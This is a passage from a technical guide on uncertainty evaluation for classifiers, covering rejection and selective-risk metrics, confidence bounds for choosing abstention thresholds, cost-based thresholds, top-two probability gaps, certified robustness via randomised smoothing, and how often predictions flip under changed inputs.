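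RER is useful for a system that handles a steady stream of inputs, because it shows how many errors per 1,000 inputs will go unnoticed. But a low RER can be misleading on its own. If a classifier answers only 2% of its inputs and gets half of those wrong, its RER is 1% but its selective risk is 50%.

### What five uncertainty methods gave up in accuracy

Henne and colleagues compared five ways of obtaining a confidence:

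- the plain softmax confidence;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of one network with random parts switched off (100 runs here);
- deep ensembles, here of seven networks;
- learned confidence, an extra output trained to estimate whether the prediction is right;
- evidential deep learning, which estimates in a single run how much evidence there is for each class.

The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs in 43 classes, with thresholds from 0 to 0.995. The traffic-sign tests excluded evidential learning because it performed too poorly on that dataset.

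Deep ensembles offered the best trade-off on all three datasets. On the digits, a suitable threshold cut RER from 0.3% to below 0.1% and lowered RAR only slightly. Monte Carlo dropout could reduce RER further, but accuracy then fell by almost four percentage points. Henne and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the digit results, because the differences often amount to only a handful of images.

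Removing errors meant withholding more correct answers on CIFAR-10. RER could fall from almost 12% to 2%, but only if RAR fell to 75%. Without a threshold, RAR must have been about 88%, so for every 100 images the system withheld about 10 wrong answers and 13 right ones. Selective risk among the remaining 77 answers was about 2.6%. Learned confidence came second on this dataset, and evidential learning did almost as well as Monte Carlo dropout.

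On the traffic signs, learned confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and softmax performed similarly. Softmax did better than Henne and colleagues had expected, but the other methods could reach a lower RER, probably because softmax gave some wrong answers a confidence above 0.995, the highest threshold tested.

The comparison is not entirely even because learned confidence used a larger network, which made it work much better, while the other methods used a small six-layer network. Softmax confidence from the larger network was much less useful for reducing RER on CIFAR-10, so the ranking of the methods may depend on the network.

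A threshold chosen for one method doesn't carry over to another. For Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, thresholds of around 0.8 separated right from wrong answers well. Learned confidence and evidential learning gave low values to most wrong answers but also to some right ones, so even a low threshold withheld some right answers.

### From a tolerable error to a threshold

Henne and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the application. A user can make it in four steps:

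1. Decide how much error is tolerable, and whether the limit applies to RER or to selective risk.
2. On held-out data, find the lowest threshold that meets the limit with some margin.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. Check the threshold on fresh data that played no part in choosing it.

The third step is necessary because, as Jürgens and colleagues point out, a threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit on held-out data can still let it exceed the limit on new data. In the ten-row table, a threshold of 0.92 leaves no errors but keeps only three predictions. Even a classifier that is right only half the time would get three in a row correct one time in eight.

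The Clopper–Pearson bound makes this precise. If k of n kept predictions are wrong, the bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would occur with only a small probability δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j}\,(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

Setting δ to 0.05 gives 95% confidence. With no errors, the equation reduces to b = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n at this level. If 300 kept predictions are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. The bound is 63% for the three predictions above 0.92, and 52% for the seven above 0.65, which include one error.

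The table below shows how many kept predictions are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that selective risk is at most 1% or 5%.

| Errors among the kept predictions | To show at most 1% | To show at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |
| 3 | 773 | 153 |

The same formula gives a bound on RER if n is the number of all predictions instead of the number kept.

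These numbers apply to a single threshold chosen without looking at the data used for the bound. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose the threshold on one part of the held-out data and calculate the bound on another. Using the same data for both requires a correction for the number of thresholds tried, since one of them may look good by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by that number. With 21 candidate thresholds, showing a selective risk of at most 1% takes about 600 error-free predictions instead of 299. The candidates must be fixed in advance. If the chosen threshold fails the check on fresh data, testing another on the same data also requires a correction.

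Jürgens and colleagues use an algorithm that searches for the threshold by repeated halving, so it tests few thresholds and needs only a small correction. They chose the threshold on half of their test spectra and checked it on the other half, with δ = 0.001. When they counted a prediction as right if the correct molecule was among the top 20 candidates, the algorithm could keep up to 87% of the spectra at a tolerated error of 50%. When only the top candidate counted, it could keep just a small subset, because the model was right only about 13% of the time. The observed error stayed below the tolerated error in every case.

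### A guaranteed error rate on CIFAR-10

Gogulapati applied the Bonferroni approach to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.92% accuracy. Gogulapati tested 21 fixed candidate thresholds for each of five scores with 250, 500 and 1,000 labelled calibration images, a total of 315 combinations. Dividing δ = 0.05 by 315 gives a guarantee that covers all of them at once. Among the thresholds whose bound was within the tolerated selective risk of 5%, the procedure picked the one that kept the most calibration images.

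With plain confidence and 1,000 calibration images, the chosen threshold kept 845 images, of which the classifier got 15 (1.8%) wrong. The bound on the error rate was 4.04% with the correction and would have been about 2.7% without it. On the 10,000 test images, the classifier answered 84.80% and got 2.06% of those wrong. In Henne and colleagues' metrics, RER fell from 7.1% to 1.75% and RAR from 92.9% to 83.05%. The threshold withheld 533 wrong answers and 987 correct ones.

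The tolerated error (5%) is a requirement, the bound (4.04%) is the only guarantee, and the observed error (2.06%) is a measurement. The observed error is much lower than the bound because the bound has to allow for the possibility that any of the 315 combinations had a low error by chance. Testing fewer combinations could allow the classifier to answer more images, though Gogulapati didn't try this.

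With fewer calibration images, the bound is looser and the threshold has to be stricter. Coverage with plain confidence fell to 80.36% with 500 images and 70.79% with 250. Another score measured how far the network's internal representation of an image lay from the average for its predicted class. With 250 images, no threshold on this score met the 5% limit, so the procedure rejected every image, an outcome that a system designer should plan for.

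The experiment used one training run on one dataset. The guarantee covers only the average error rate on images from the same source as the calibration data, so it doesn't apply to individual images or after a distribution shift.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain. An input may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A confidence threshold mainly catches ambiguous inputs, since a classifier can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar one. A separate filter can compare inputs with the training data and reject unfamiliar ones before they reach the classifier. The distance score might help with this, but Gogulapati tested it only on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

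### The coverage without errors

Some studies report the largest coverage at which a classifier makes no errors. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) classified 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal. They compared the better of two networks with an ensemble of both. Accuracy was similar, at 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the ensemble. The single network could answer 18.3% of the images without an error and the ensemble 72.8%, although the ensemble's ECE was worse (0.034 against 0.025).

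The contrast is striking but unreliable, because each figure depends on the position of a single error. One mislabelled image near the top of the ranking could explain the single network's low value. The ensemble's advantage in AURC, 0.0022 against 0.0045, is better evidence because it appeared in all five parts of the data.

About 668 answers without an error would only show that the ensemble's true error rate is below roughly 0.45%, even if its threshold had been fixed in advance. The actual uncertainty is larger because the threshold comes from the same predictions that appear to confirm it. Albzour and Lam warn against treating this threshold as validated for clinical use.

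### Thresholds when errors have different costs

In cervical screening, a missed abnormal cell is worse than a false alarm. The ensemble made fewer errors than the single network (25 against 31) because it raised 11 false alarms instead of 21, but it missed 14 abnormal cells instead of 10. If a missed cell is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the single network is the better choice when the classifier must label every image.

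That ratio depends heavily on the mix of cases. Nearly three quarters of the images showed abnormal cells, whereas most samples in real screening are normal. If only 5% were abnormal and each network kept the same error rates within each class, a missed cell would have to be about 130 times as bad as a false alarm for the single network to be better. The difference of four missed cells could also be due to chance.

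Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive the best threshold for given costs. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs L, and declining to answer costs C. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and declining is worth −C. The classifier should therefore answer if

$$p \ge \frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and declining loses nothing, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.90. If declining loses 2 points, the threshold falls to 0.70. If declining loses as much as a wrong answer, the classifier should always answer.

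A classifier's confidence can stand in for p only if it is calibrated, so ECE matters here even though it has no effect on PRR. With L = 4 and C = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 0.60. On the ten rows, this threshold keeps six correct and two wrong answers and withholds two, for a total of 6 − 8 − 2 = −4. A threshold of 0.65 raises the total to 6 − 4 − 3 = −1. The difference comes from row 8, a wrong answer with confidence 0.62, and could easily be chance. With enough data, a user can find the confidence at which observed accuracy reaches the value in the formula, or calculate the total for each candidate threshold.

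When the cost of an error depends on the class, each predicted class can have its own threshold. Suppose a missed abnormal cell costs 99, a false alarm costs 4, and referring an image to a specialist costs 2. The classifier should then answer "normal" only when its confidence is at least about 0.98. The threshold for "abnormal" is 0.5, and with two classes the confidence is never below 0.5, so the classifier never needs to refer those answers. Each threshold needs its own bound, calculated from the errors among the answers for that class.

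### The cost of referring cases to people

The penalty for declining includes the time of the person who takes over, the delay, and the chance that they are also wrong. This penalty is often hard to quantify, but an organisation may know how many referred cases its staff can handle. Lei and colleagues prove that for any limit on referrals, there is a penalty per referral that produces the same best policy. That penalty equals the benefit of being able to refer one more case.

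Suppose staff can review three of the ten predictions in the table. If all errors cost the same, they should review the three least confident, which means setting the threshold between 0.62 and 0.71. With L = 4 and calibrated confidence, the formula converts this range into a referral cost between 0.45 and 0.90. Hiring another reviewer would be worthwhile if it cost less than that per case.

The referral cost can also change which model is best. Lei and colleagues scored 20 language models by the value of their answers and refusals. The ranking hardly changed for refusal costs between 0.5 and 4, but it changed substantially at costs of 16 or more, where models that frequently refused dropped relative to models that answered more.

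### Costs that rejection curves cannot show

PRR, AURC, RER and RAR depend only on where the wrong answers fall in the confidence ranking. Lei and colleagues prove that any such measure gives two classifiers the same score if their errors fall in the same places, however harmful those errors are. In the ten-row table, suppose that one of the errors in rows 4 and 10 is a missed tumour and the other a harmless false alarm. Each of the four measures has the same value whichever row the tumour is in, but with a threshold of 0.65, the case goes to a doctor if it is in row 10 and the patient goes home if it is in row 4.

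To measure the difference, Lei and colleagues calculate the average value per input after each possible number of rejections and take the area under the resulting curve. Exchanging two errors with costs L₁ and L₂, in places r and s, changes this area by

$$\frac{(s-r)\,(L_2-L_1)}{N^2}$$

With costs of 1 and 50 in places 4 and 10, the difference is 6 × 49/100 = 2.94. For comparison, a correct answer is worth 1.

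PRR and AURC can even rank the worse classifier higher. Suppose two classifiers differ only in one error, with answers ranked from most to least confident. The first classifier's error is in 4th place and carries a penalty of 1, while the second's is in 8th place and carries a larger penalty. PRR and AURC rank the second classifier higher because its error is removed sooner as the least confident answers are rejected. The area under the value curve ranks the first higher once the penalty for the second's error exceeds 4.2.

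The proof is simple, because a measure computed only from whether answers are right or wrong contains no information about costs. An obvious remedy is to replace each error in the rejection curve with its cost. This gives high-cost errors more weight but still leaves out the value of correct answers. Lei and colleagues compare an answer that has a 10% chance of being right and an error cost of 0.1 with one that has a 90% chance and an error cost of 1. The expected costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so ranking by expected cost puts the first answer ahead, although it is very likely wrong.

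The penalties are usually estimates. For their benchmark, Lei and colleagues had language models judge which questions would have the worst consequences if answered wrongly. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the judgements of 25 people. A user who can't settle on one penalty can calculate thresholds for a plausible range. If declining has no penalty, error penalties between 9 and 99 give thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99.

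## Computing prediction stability on correct and incorrect predictions

Prediction stability is based on the top-two gap, the amount by which a prediction's highest class probability exceeds that of the runner-up. If prediction i has the highest probability p_i⁽¹⁾ and the second-highest p_i⁽²⁾, its gap is

$$g_i = p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}$$

A gap of 0 means that two classes tie for first place, and a gap of 1 means that one class has all the probability. Fraunhofer IKS's Robuscope averages the gap over the R correct predictions and, separately, over the W incorrect ones:

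$$S_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\,\text{right}} g_i \qquad S_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} g_i$$

The label only determines which average a prediction belongs to. Row 1 of the ten-row table is correct and has a gap of 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. Doing the same for the other rows gives

$$S_{\text{correct}} = \frac{0.97 + 0.91 + 0.88 + 0.76 + 0.68 + 0.48 + 0.15}{7} = 0.69$$

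$$S_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{0.84 + 0.32 + 0.04}{3} = 0.40$$

### Why the gap should be large for right answers and small for wrong ones

According to Fraunhofer IKS, a stable model leaves a large enough gap between the correct result and the alternatives that minor changes don't alter its answer. When the model is wrong, a small gap is better because it shows that the model is unsure.

The argument about correct answers concerns changes to the input, so predictions on unchanged inputs can't provide evidence about it. They can provide evidence only about error detection, which is the concern of the argument about wrong answers. A small gap on a wrong answer also doesn't mean the classifier nearly got it right. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12, the correct class may be the one given 0.12.

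The two averages can combine in four ways:

| Mean gap when correct | Mean gap when incorrect | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Small gaps give useful warning of errors |
| High | High | The classifier is sure of nearly everything, including its mistakes |
| Low | Low | The classifier is underconfident, or the inputs are hard |
| Low | High | The classifier is surest when it is wrong, or the file contains a mistake |

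When the average gap is low on both correct and incorrect predictions, accuracy helps to explain why. A classifier that is right 95% of the time but has a mean gap of only 0.2 is badly underconfident, because its mean confidence can't be higher than 0.60. If it were right half the time, the same gaps might be appropriate. A classifier with low averages can also have excellent error detection. The share-price model B of Galil and colleagues has small gaps throughout, but every correct answer has a larger gap than every wrong one.

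If the gap is low for correct answers and high for wrong ones, the labels and the probabilities may list the classes in different orders, which is the first thing to check. This mismatch would cause most of the confident correct answers to count as wrong, and the few predictions that match their labels by accident are likely to be less confident. Accuracy would also be very low.

### How one confident error changes the result

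Row 4 contributes 0.84 of the 1.20 in the sum for incorrect predictions. Without it, the average would be 0.18 instead of 0.40. Leaving it out would be wrong because it is the error a user most needs to know about. But the average poorly summarizes three gaps as different as 0.84, 0.32 and 0.04.

One prediction can move an average over W errors by as much as 1/W, so a large test set doesn't help if it contains few errors. If the gaps of the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is 0.29, and the standard error of their average is about 0.09 with ten errors and 0.03 with 100. The low value for the ten rows could plausibly be due to chance, since the average gap of the three errors is 0.40 or less in 15 of their 120 possible placements.

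It is therefore worth reporting a few more figures beside the averages:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | 7 | 3 |
| Mean gap | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Median gap | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Share with a gap above 0.8 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

The median is less sensitive to a single extreme value, so it can hide a large gap. Here it would still be 0.32 if row 4 had a gap of 0.33 instead of 0.84. The share of errors with a gap above 0.8 includes row 4, but a limit of 0.85 would exclude it, so analysts should choose the limit before they see the results. Separate histograms of the gaps for correct and incorrect predictions don't require a limit.

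Robuscope's sample report includes most of these figures for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 83% accuracy. Fraunhofer IKS gives a prediction stability of 0.85 for correct predictions and 0.44 for incorrect ones. The gap is above 0.8 for 77% of the correct predictions and 17% of the incorrect ones, which the institute considers a significant number of highly confident errors. At 83% accuracy, this means that about 64% of all images are classified correctly with a gap above 0.8, and about 3% incorrectly. Roughly one in 24 predictions with a gap above 0.8 is wrong, compared with one in six overall.

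The values also differ between classes, ranging from 0.66 for cats to 0.95 for ships on correct predictions, and from 0.40 for deer and horses to 0.53 for airplanes and automobiles on incorrect ones. Automobiles have high values for both correct (0.92) and incorrect (0.53) predictions, so errors in that class tend to be harder to detect from prediction stability than errors among horses.

Per-class values depend on even fewer errors than the overall averages. Fraunhofer IKS recommends 30 entries per class, which would yield only one or two errors at an error rate of 5%. Analysts should also state how they assigned errors to classes, because a cat mistaken for a dog could count under either class.

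### What the runner-up adds to confidence

With two classes, prediction stability is mean confidence on a different scale, so it adds no information. The runner-up's probability is 1 − p, where p is the confidence, so the gap between the two probabilities is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A prediction stability of 0.85, for example, corresponds to a mean confidence of 0.925. *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) calls the gap "margin confidence" and writes the two-class version as |2p − 1|, because p there is the probability of class 1, whichever class the model predicts.

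With more than two classes, predictions with the same confidence can have different gaps between the highest and second-highest probabilities. If these are 0.5 and 0.45, the gap is 0.05 and a reviewer knows which two classes to compare. If they are 0.5 and 0.05, the gap is 0.45 and the other half of the probability is spread over at least ten classes.

The possible difference shrinks as confidence rises. With K classes and a confidence p of at least 0.5,

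$$2p - 1 \;\le\; g \;\le\; \frac{Kp - 1}{K - 1}$$

For a given confidence, the gap between the top two probabilities is smallest when the runner-up has all the remaining probability and largest when the other classes share it equally. With ten classes, the gap ranges from 0 to 0.44 at a confidence of 0.5, but only from 0.90 to 0.94 at a confidence of 0.95. Any prediction with a confidence of at least 0.9 has a gap of at least 0.8. If a classifier gives most of its correct answers at high confidence, its stability on those answers therefore adds little information beyond their mean confidence.

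When two predictions have the same confidence, the one with the larger gap isn't necessarily more likely to be right. If the classifier has full-vector calibration, both of the predictions at 0.5 above have an even chance of being right. The gap can be better than confidence for detecting errors only if the probabilities are miscalibrated. In the ten-row table, gap and confidence put the rows in the same order, so rejecting the smallest gaps first gives the same PRR of 0.52.

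The gap between the top two probabilities may be more useful for finding predictions that change easily. *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment* examined quantization, which shrinks a network by storing its numbers with less precision. The top two probabilities were often close on inputs where the original and quantized networks disagreed, and the gap identified these inputs better than other uncertainty measures did.

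### The gap in active learning and abstention

Researchers used the top-two gap long before Robuscope, mainly to decide which data to label. In active learning, a program aims to choose the unlabelled examples from which the classifier can learn most, and a person labels them. One simple rule chooses the example with the lowest confidence, but it ignores the probabilities of the other classes. Margin sampling, which goes back to *Active Hidden Markov Models for Information Extraction* (Scheffer, Decomain and Wrobel, 2001), chooses the example with the smallest top-two gap.

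Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2009), in *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification*, call the same quantity "best-versus-second-best". They prefer it to entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all classes, and compare two predictions in a ten-class problem to show why. In the first, two classes have nearly equal probabilities and the entropy is 1.34. In the second, one class is clearly the most probable, but many small probabilities raise the entropy to 1.69. Selecting by entropy would therefore send the second example for labelling, although the first is more ambiguous. The problem gets worse as the number of classes grows.

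Joshi and colleagues mostly used support vector machines, an older type of classifier that separates classes with a boundary. With two classes, the example with the smallest gap is also the one closest to this boundary. The idea that a large gap protects an answer against minor changes also assumes that the gap reflects distance from the boundary, though a neural network's probabilities don't measure distance directly.

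The gap is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it. In some experiments, Joshi and colleagues started with as few as two training examples for 100 classes. The probabilities were then unreliable, and choosing examples by the gap worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing by the gap quickly became much better as the training set grew.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses the difference between the two highest logits to decide when to abstain, and found only one earlier work that had considered such margins for this purpose. This logit margin equals ln(p⁽¹⁾/p⁽²⁾), so it can be computed from the predicted probabilities. Unlike the probability gap, p⁽¹⁾ − p⁽²⁾, it has no upper limit. Changing the top two probabilities from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001 raises the gap from 0.98 to 0.9998 and the logit margin from 4.6 to 9.2.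 Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change how predictions rank by logit margin, but it can change how they rank by softmax confidence.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) treats the logit margin as a standard baseline for detecting errors and cites careful evaluations in which more elaborate scores rarely outperformed such baselines.

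### When the mean gaps and AUROC disagree

The two averages can be combined by subtracting one from the other, which gives 0.69 − 0.40 = 0.29 for the ten rows. Medical statistics has a similar measure, the discrimination slope, which *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* attributes to Yates. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, it is the mean predicted probability for patients who returned to hospital minus the mean for those who did not. The difference between the two stability values has the same form, with correct and incorrect answers in place of the two groups of patients and the gap in place of the predicted probability.

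This difference depends on the size of the gaps, while AUROC for error detection depends only on the order of the confidences. The two can therefore rank classifiers differently. Suppose two classifiers each sort six inputs into two classes and get four right:

| | Gaps when correct | Gaps when incorrect | Difference between means | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.75 |
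| Classifier Y | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.625 − 0.45 = 0.175 | 1 |

With two classes, the gap and the confidence rank predictions in the same order, so either can be used to compute AUROC. Classifier X has a much larger difference between its means than classifier Y, but only six of its eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer are in the right order, compared with all eight for Y. A system that abstains would do better with Y, because a gap threshold of 0.52 withholds both of its errors and no correct answers. Withholding both of X's errors also withholds a correct answer.

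Making a classifier's probabilities more extreme can increase the difference between its two stability values. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares a true model, whose discrimination slope is 0.163, with ten alternatives. One of these ranks people in the same order as the true model, so its AUROC is the same, but its probabilities are far too extreme. Its discrimination slope is 0.320, nearly twice the true model's, although by Brier score it appears worse than giving everyone the average risk. Temperature scaling can likewise change both stability values without changing any predicted class.

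The average for incorrect predictions can be especially misleading on its own. Hendrycks and Gimpel report a mean confidence of 86% on the errors of their handwritten-digit network and 66% on those of their CIFAR-100 network. By the bounds above, the mean gap on errors must be at least 0.72 for the digit network and at most 0.66 for the CIFAR-100 network. Despite its larger gap on errors, the digit network has the higher AUROC, 0.97 compared with 0.87, so its confidence must usually be even higher on correct predictions than on errors.

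Comparing classifiers that make different errors is harder still. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns against using error-detection metrics such as AUROC to compare different models directly, and the same caution applies to prediction stability. If the classifier in the ten-row table had got row 10 right with the same probabilities, its stability would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.61 for correct predictions and risen from 0.40 to 0.58 for incorrect ones. As with PRR, both values would look worse even though it made one fewer error.

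Prediction stability shows how decisive a classifier is on its correct and on its incorrect predictions, and in particular whether it tends to be nearly certain when it is wrong. AUROC or PRR better measures how well the classifier separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Deciding whether a value is good

Robuscope's sample report rates the stability of 0.85 for correct predictions "very good" and the 0.44 for incorrect predictions "high", and strongly advises the user to address the high stability of incorrect predictions. But it gives no cut-offs for these grades and cites no validation of them. AUROC has no firm grading scale either. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest that values above 0.90 are excellent and values from 0.70 to 0.80 are fair, but they call this interpretation debatable and imprecise.

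A universal cut-off for prediction stability would be hard to justify, because suitable values depend on the task. If many images are ambiguous, a good classifier should have small gaps on them even when it answers correctly. A stability of 0.66 for cats may be partly due to some cats looking like dogs in small photographs.

Comparing two versions of the same classifier on the same inputs is more informative, if the analyst also checks which errors have changed. The bootstrap can give an interval for each average. Another useful reference is the pair of values the classifier would have if its probabilities were calibrated.

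## Testing whether stable predictions survive changed inputs

"Stability" can mean how far the classifier's probabilities would have to move before another class took the lead, which the top-two gap measures. It can also mean how much the input would have to change to cause such a move, which the gap alone doesn't measure. The OECD's *Robustness Metrics*, a catalogue entry for a software library, uses the word in the second sense, for predictions and probabilities that persist under natural changes to the input. Values called "stability" are therefore not comparable across tools.

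### How far the probabilities must move

If the top class leads the second by g, the smallest change that produces a tie moves g/2 of probability from the first class to the second. Row 9 of the ten-row table has probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40, so a shift of 0.075 produces a tie. In row 1, a tie takes a shift of 0.485. If no class probability changes by more than d, the lead shrinks by at most 2d, so the predicted class can change only if g ≤ 2d.

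This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the probabilities may also move towards the top class or a third class. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) tested it on text classifiers that processed identical texts in different batches, using low-precision numbers. Batching affects rounding, which slightly alters the probabilities. All 375 changed predictions met the condition, but only 56.5% of the predictions that met it changed. Overall, 30.6% of predictions with gaps below 0.01 changed, compared with 0.18% of those with gaps of 0.25 or more.

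### From probabilities to inputs

To say anything about inputs, one needs to know how quickly the probabilities respond to them. Suppose no class probability changes by more than L per unit of input change. A change of size r then moves each probability by at most Lr and shrinks the lead by at most 2Lr, so the answer is safe as long as

$$r < \frac{g}{2L}$$

L is called a Lipschitz constant. With L = 2, the prediction for row 1 is guaranteed to stay the same for input changes smaller than 0.97/4, or 0.24, and the prediction for row 9 for changes smaller than 0.04. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. Row 4 is wrong, but its limit is 0.21, which is larger than row 5's.

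A file of probabilities doesn't contain L, and two classifiers with identical files can have very different values of L. If L is 200, row 1's prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only for input changes of up to 0.0024. Temperature scaling shows that the gap doesn't measure the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. A temperature of 0.1 raises row 9's gap from 0.15 to 0.92, and it also raises L. Every input keeps its predicted class, so the distance doesn't change.

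Finding L for a neural network is hard. A value that holds for all inputs has to cover the steepest point, which usually makes the guaranteed distance tiny. Estimates based on the network's gradients can instead make the distance too large. Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, point out that one such method does this when the gradients are misleading.

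### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the classifier misclassify it. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly calculates and applies the small change to the pixels that most increases the loss on the correct class, while keeping the total change within a limit.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks this way, using ten steps per image and changing no pixel value by more than 2/255. They then measured how well confidence separated clean images from attacked ones. The AUROC was 0.37, so in a random pair of one clean and one attacked image, the attacked image had the higher confidence about 63% of the time. Yet every successfully attacked image lies within 2/255 per pixel of the original, which gets a different answer. A large gap is therefore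 not evidence that the nearest different answer is far away.

Checking whether the answer stayed the same after six mild changes to the image, such as blurring, separated clean from attacked images much better, with an AUROC of 0.83. But Kalita and Singh found that an attacker who knows about the check can evade it by looking for a wrong answer that also stays the same after those changes, though far fewer attacks then succeed.

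### The certified radius of randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the search for L by replacing the classifier with one that can't respond too sharply. The method comes from Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier runs the original one on many copies of an input, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most frequent answer. If p⁽¹⁾ is the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer and p⁽²⁾ the probability of the runner-up, the smoothed answer can't change within the radius

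$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(p^{(1)}\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(p^{(2)}\big)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal distribution (0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28). The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also gives a simpler, slightly looser radius, σΦ⁻¹(p⁽¹⁾), which assumes the runner-up gets all the remaining probability.

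With σ = 0.25 and p⁽¹⁾ = 0.9, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. On a scale from 0 to 1, this radius allows a change of 0.32 in a single pixel value, or of about 0.006 (1.5 of the 255 brightness steps) in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values.

The 0.9 in this calculation is a share of noisy copies. It can't be replaced by a softmax confidence of 0.9, which is computed from one input and doesn't measure how the classifier treats the inputs around it. A classifier could be 0.9 confident in its answer for an image and still give a different answer on most noisy copies of it. The share must also be estimated. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the settings that Cohen and colleagues used: 100,000 noisy copies per image and a lower bound on p⁽¹⁾ with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the bound is 0.5 or less, the classifier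 abstains. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.99993, so no radius can exceed 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

Smoothing also gives a value for L. According to *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), √(2/(πσ²)) is a Lipschitz constant for the smoothed probabilities, which is 3.2 at σ = 0.25. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound g/(2L) gives a radius of 0.125. The direct formula gives 0.32, partly because it accounts for smoothed probabilities changing more slowly near 0 or 1 than in the middle.

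The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy, so Cohen and colleagues report the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified up to a given radius. The radius also covers only changes that are small in Euclidean distance, which can exclude changes people would hardly notice, such as a rotation of two degrees. Kalita and Singh measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images and copies rotated by that amount, after enlarging both sevenfold in each direction. The average was 15.2, or about 2 at the original size, far beyond a radius of 0.32.

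### Counting how often the answer flips

For changes like rotation, the practical alternative is to test the classifier on changed inputs. The tester chooses changes that are likely to occur in use and don't alter the correct answer, such as image corruption, reworded text or a different camera, and counts how many predicted classes change.

Suppose darker versions of the ten images change four answers in the table. Rows 7 and 9 become wrong, row 10 becomes right, and row 8 changes from one wrong class to another:

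| | Same answer | Changed to the right answer | Changed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first (7) | 5 | – | 2 |
| Wrong at first (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The overall flip rate is 40%, but it is 2 in 7 for answers that were right at first and 2 in 3 for those that were wrong. The two rates should be reported separately because a flip from a right answer usually means losing a correct prediction, while an easy flip from a wrong one is at least a sign that the prediction is unreliable. Row 4 lacks that sign because its answer stays wrong, with a confidence of 0.91.

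Accuracy falls only from 0.70 to 0.60 because two losses and one gain count as a net loss of one. Someone who knew only the two accuracies could conclude only that between one and four right answers were lost. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) calculates such limits for several test sets. On a set named Syn, with five records per class, knowing the accuracy for every class still left a range of 13.8 percentage points for the share of images classified correctly both times. That range is about as large as the observed flip rate of 13.9%. On the real data, with only two or three records per class, the accuracies for each class determined this share exactly in most classes.

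Predictions can flip often even when accuracy barely changes. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2021) ran one network on photographs that five phones took of the same pictures on a screen. Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but the network classified 14% to 17% of the pictures correctly on at least one phone and incorrectly on at least one other. In a separate test with three levels of JPEG compression, accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%, but predictions for 7.6% of the images switched between right and wrong. Confidence was low for most unstable pictures, but for a noticeable group it was very high on one phone and low on another.

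A flip rate alone also doesn't show how many right answers were lost. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one kind of prompt change flipped about 19.5% of the answers from each of two language models. Accuracy fell by 8 points for GPT-4.1-Nano, which lost more right answers, and by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which more often replaced one wrong answer with another.

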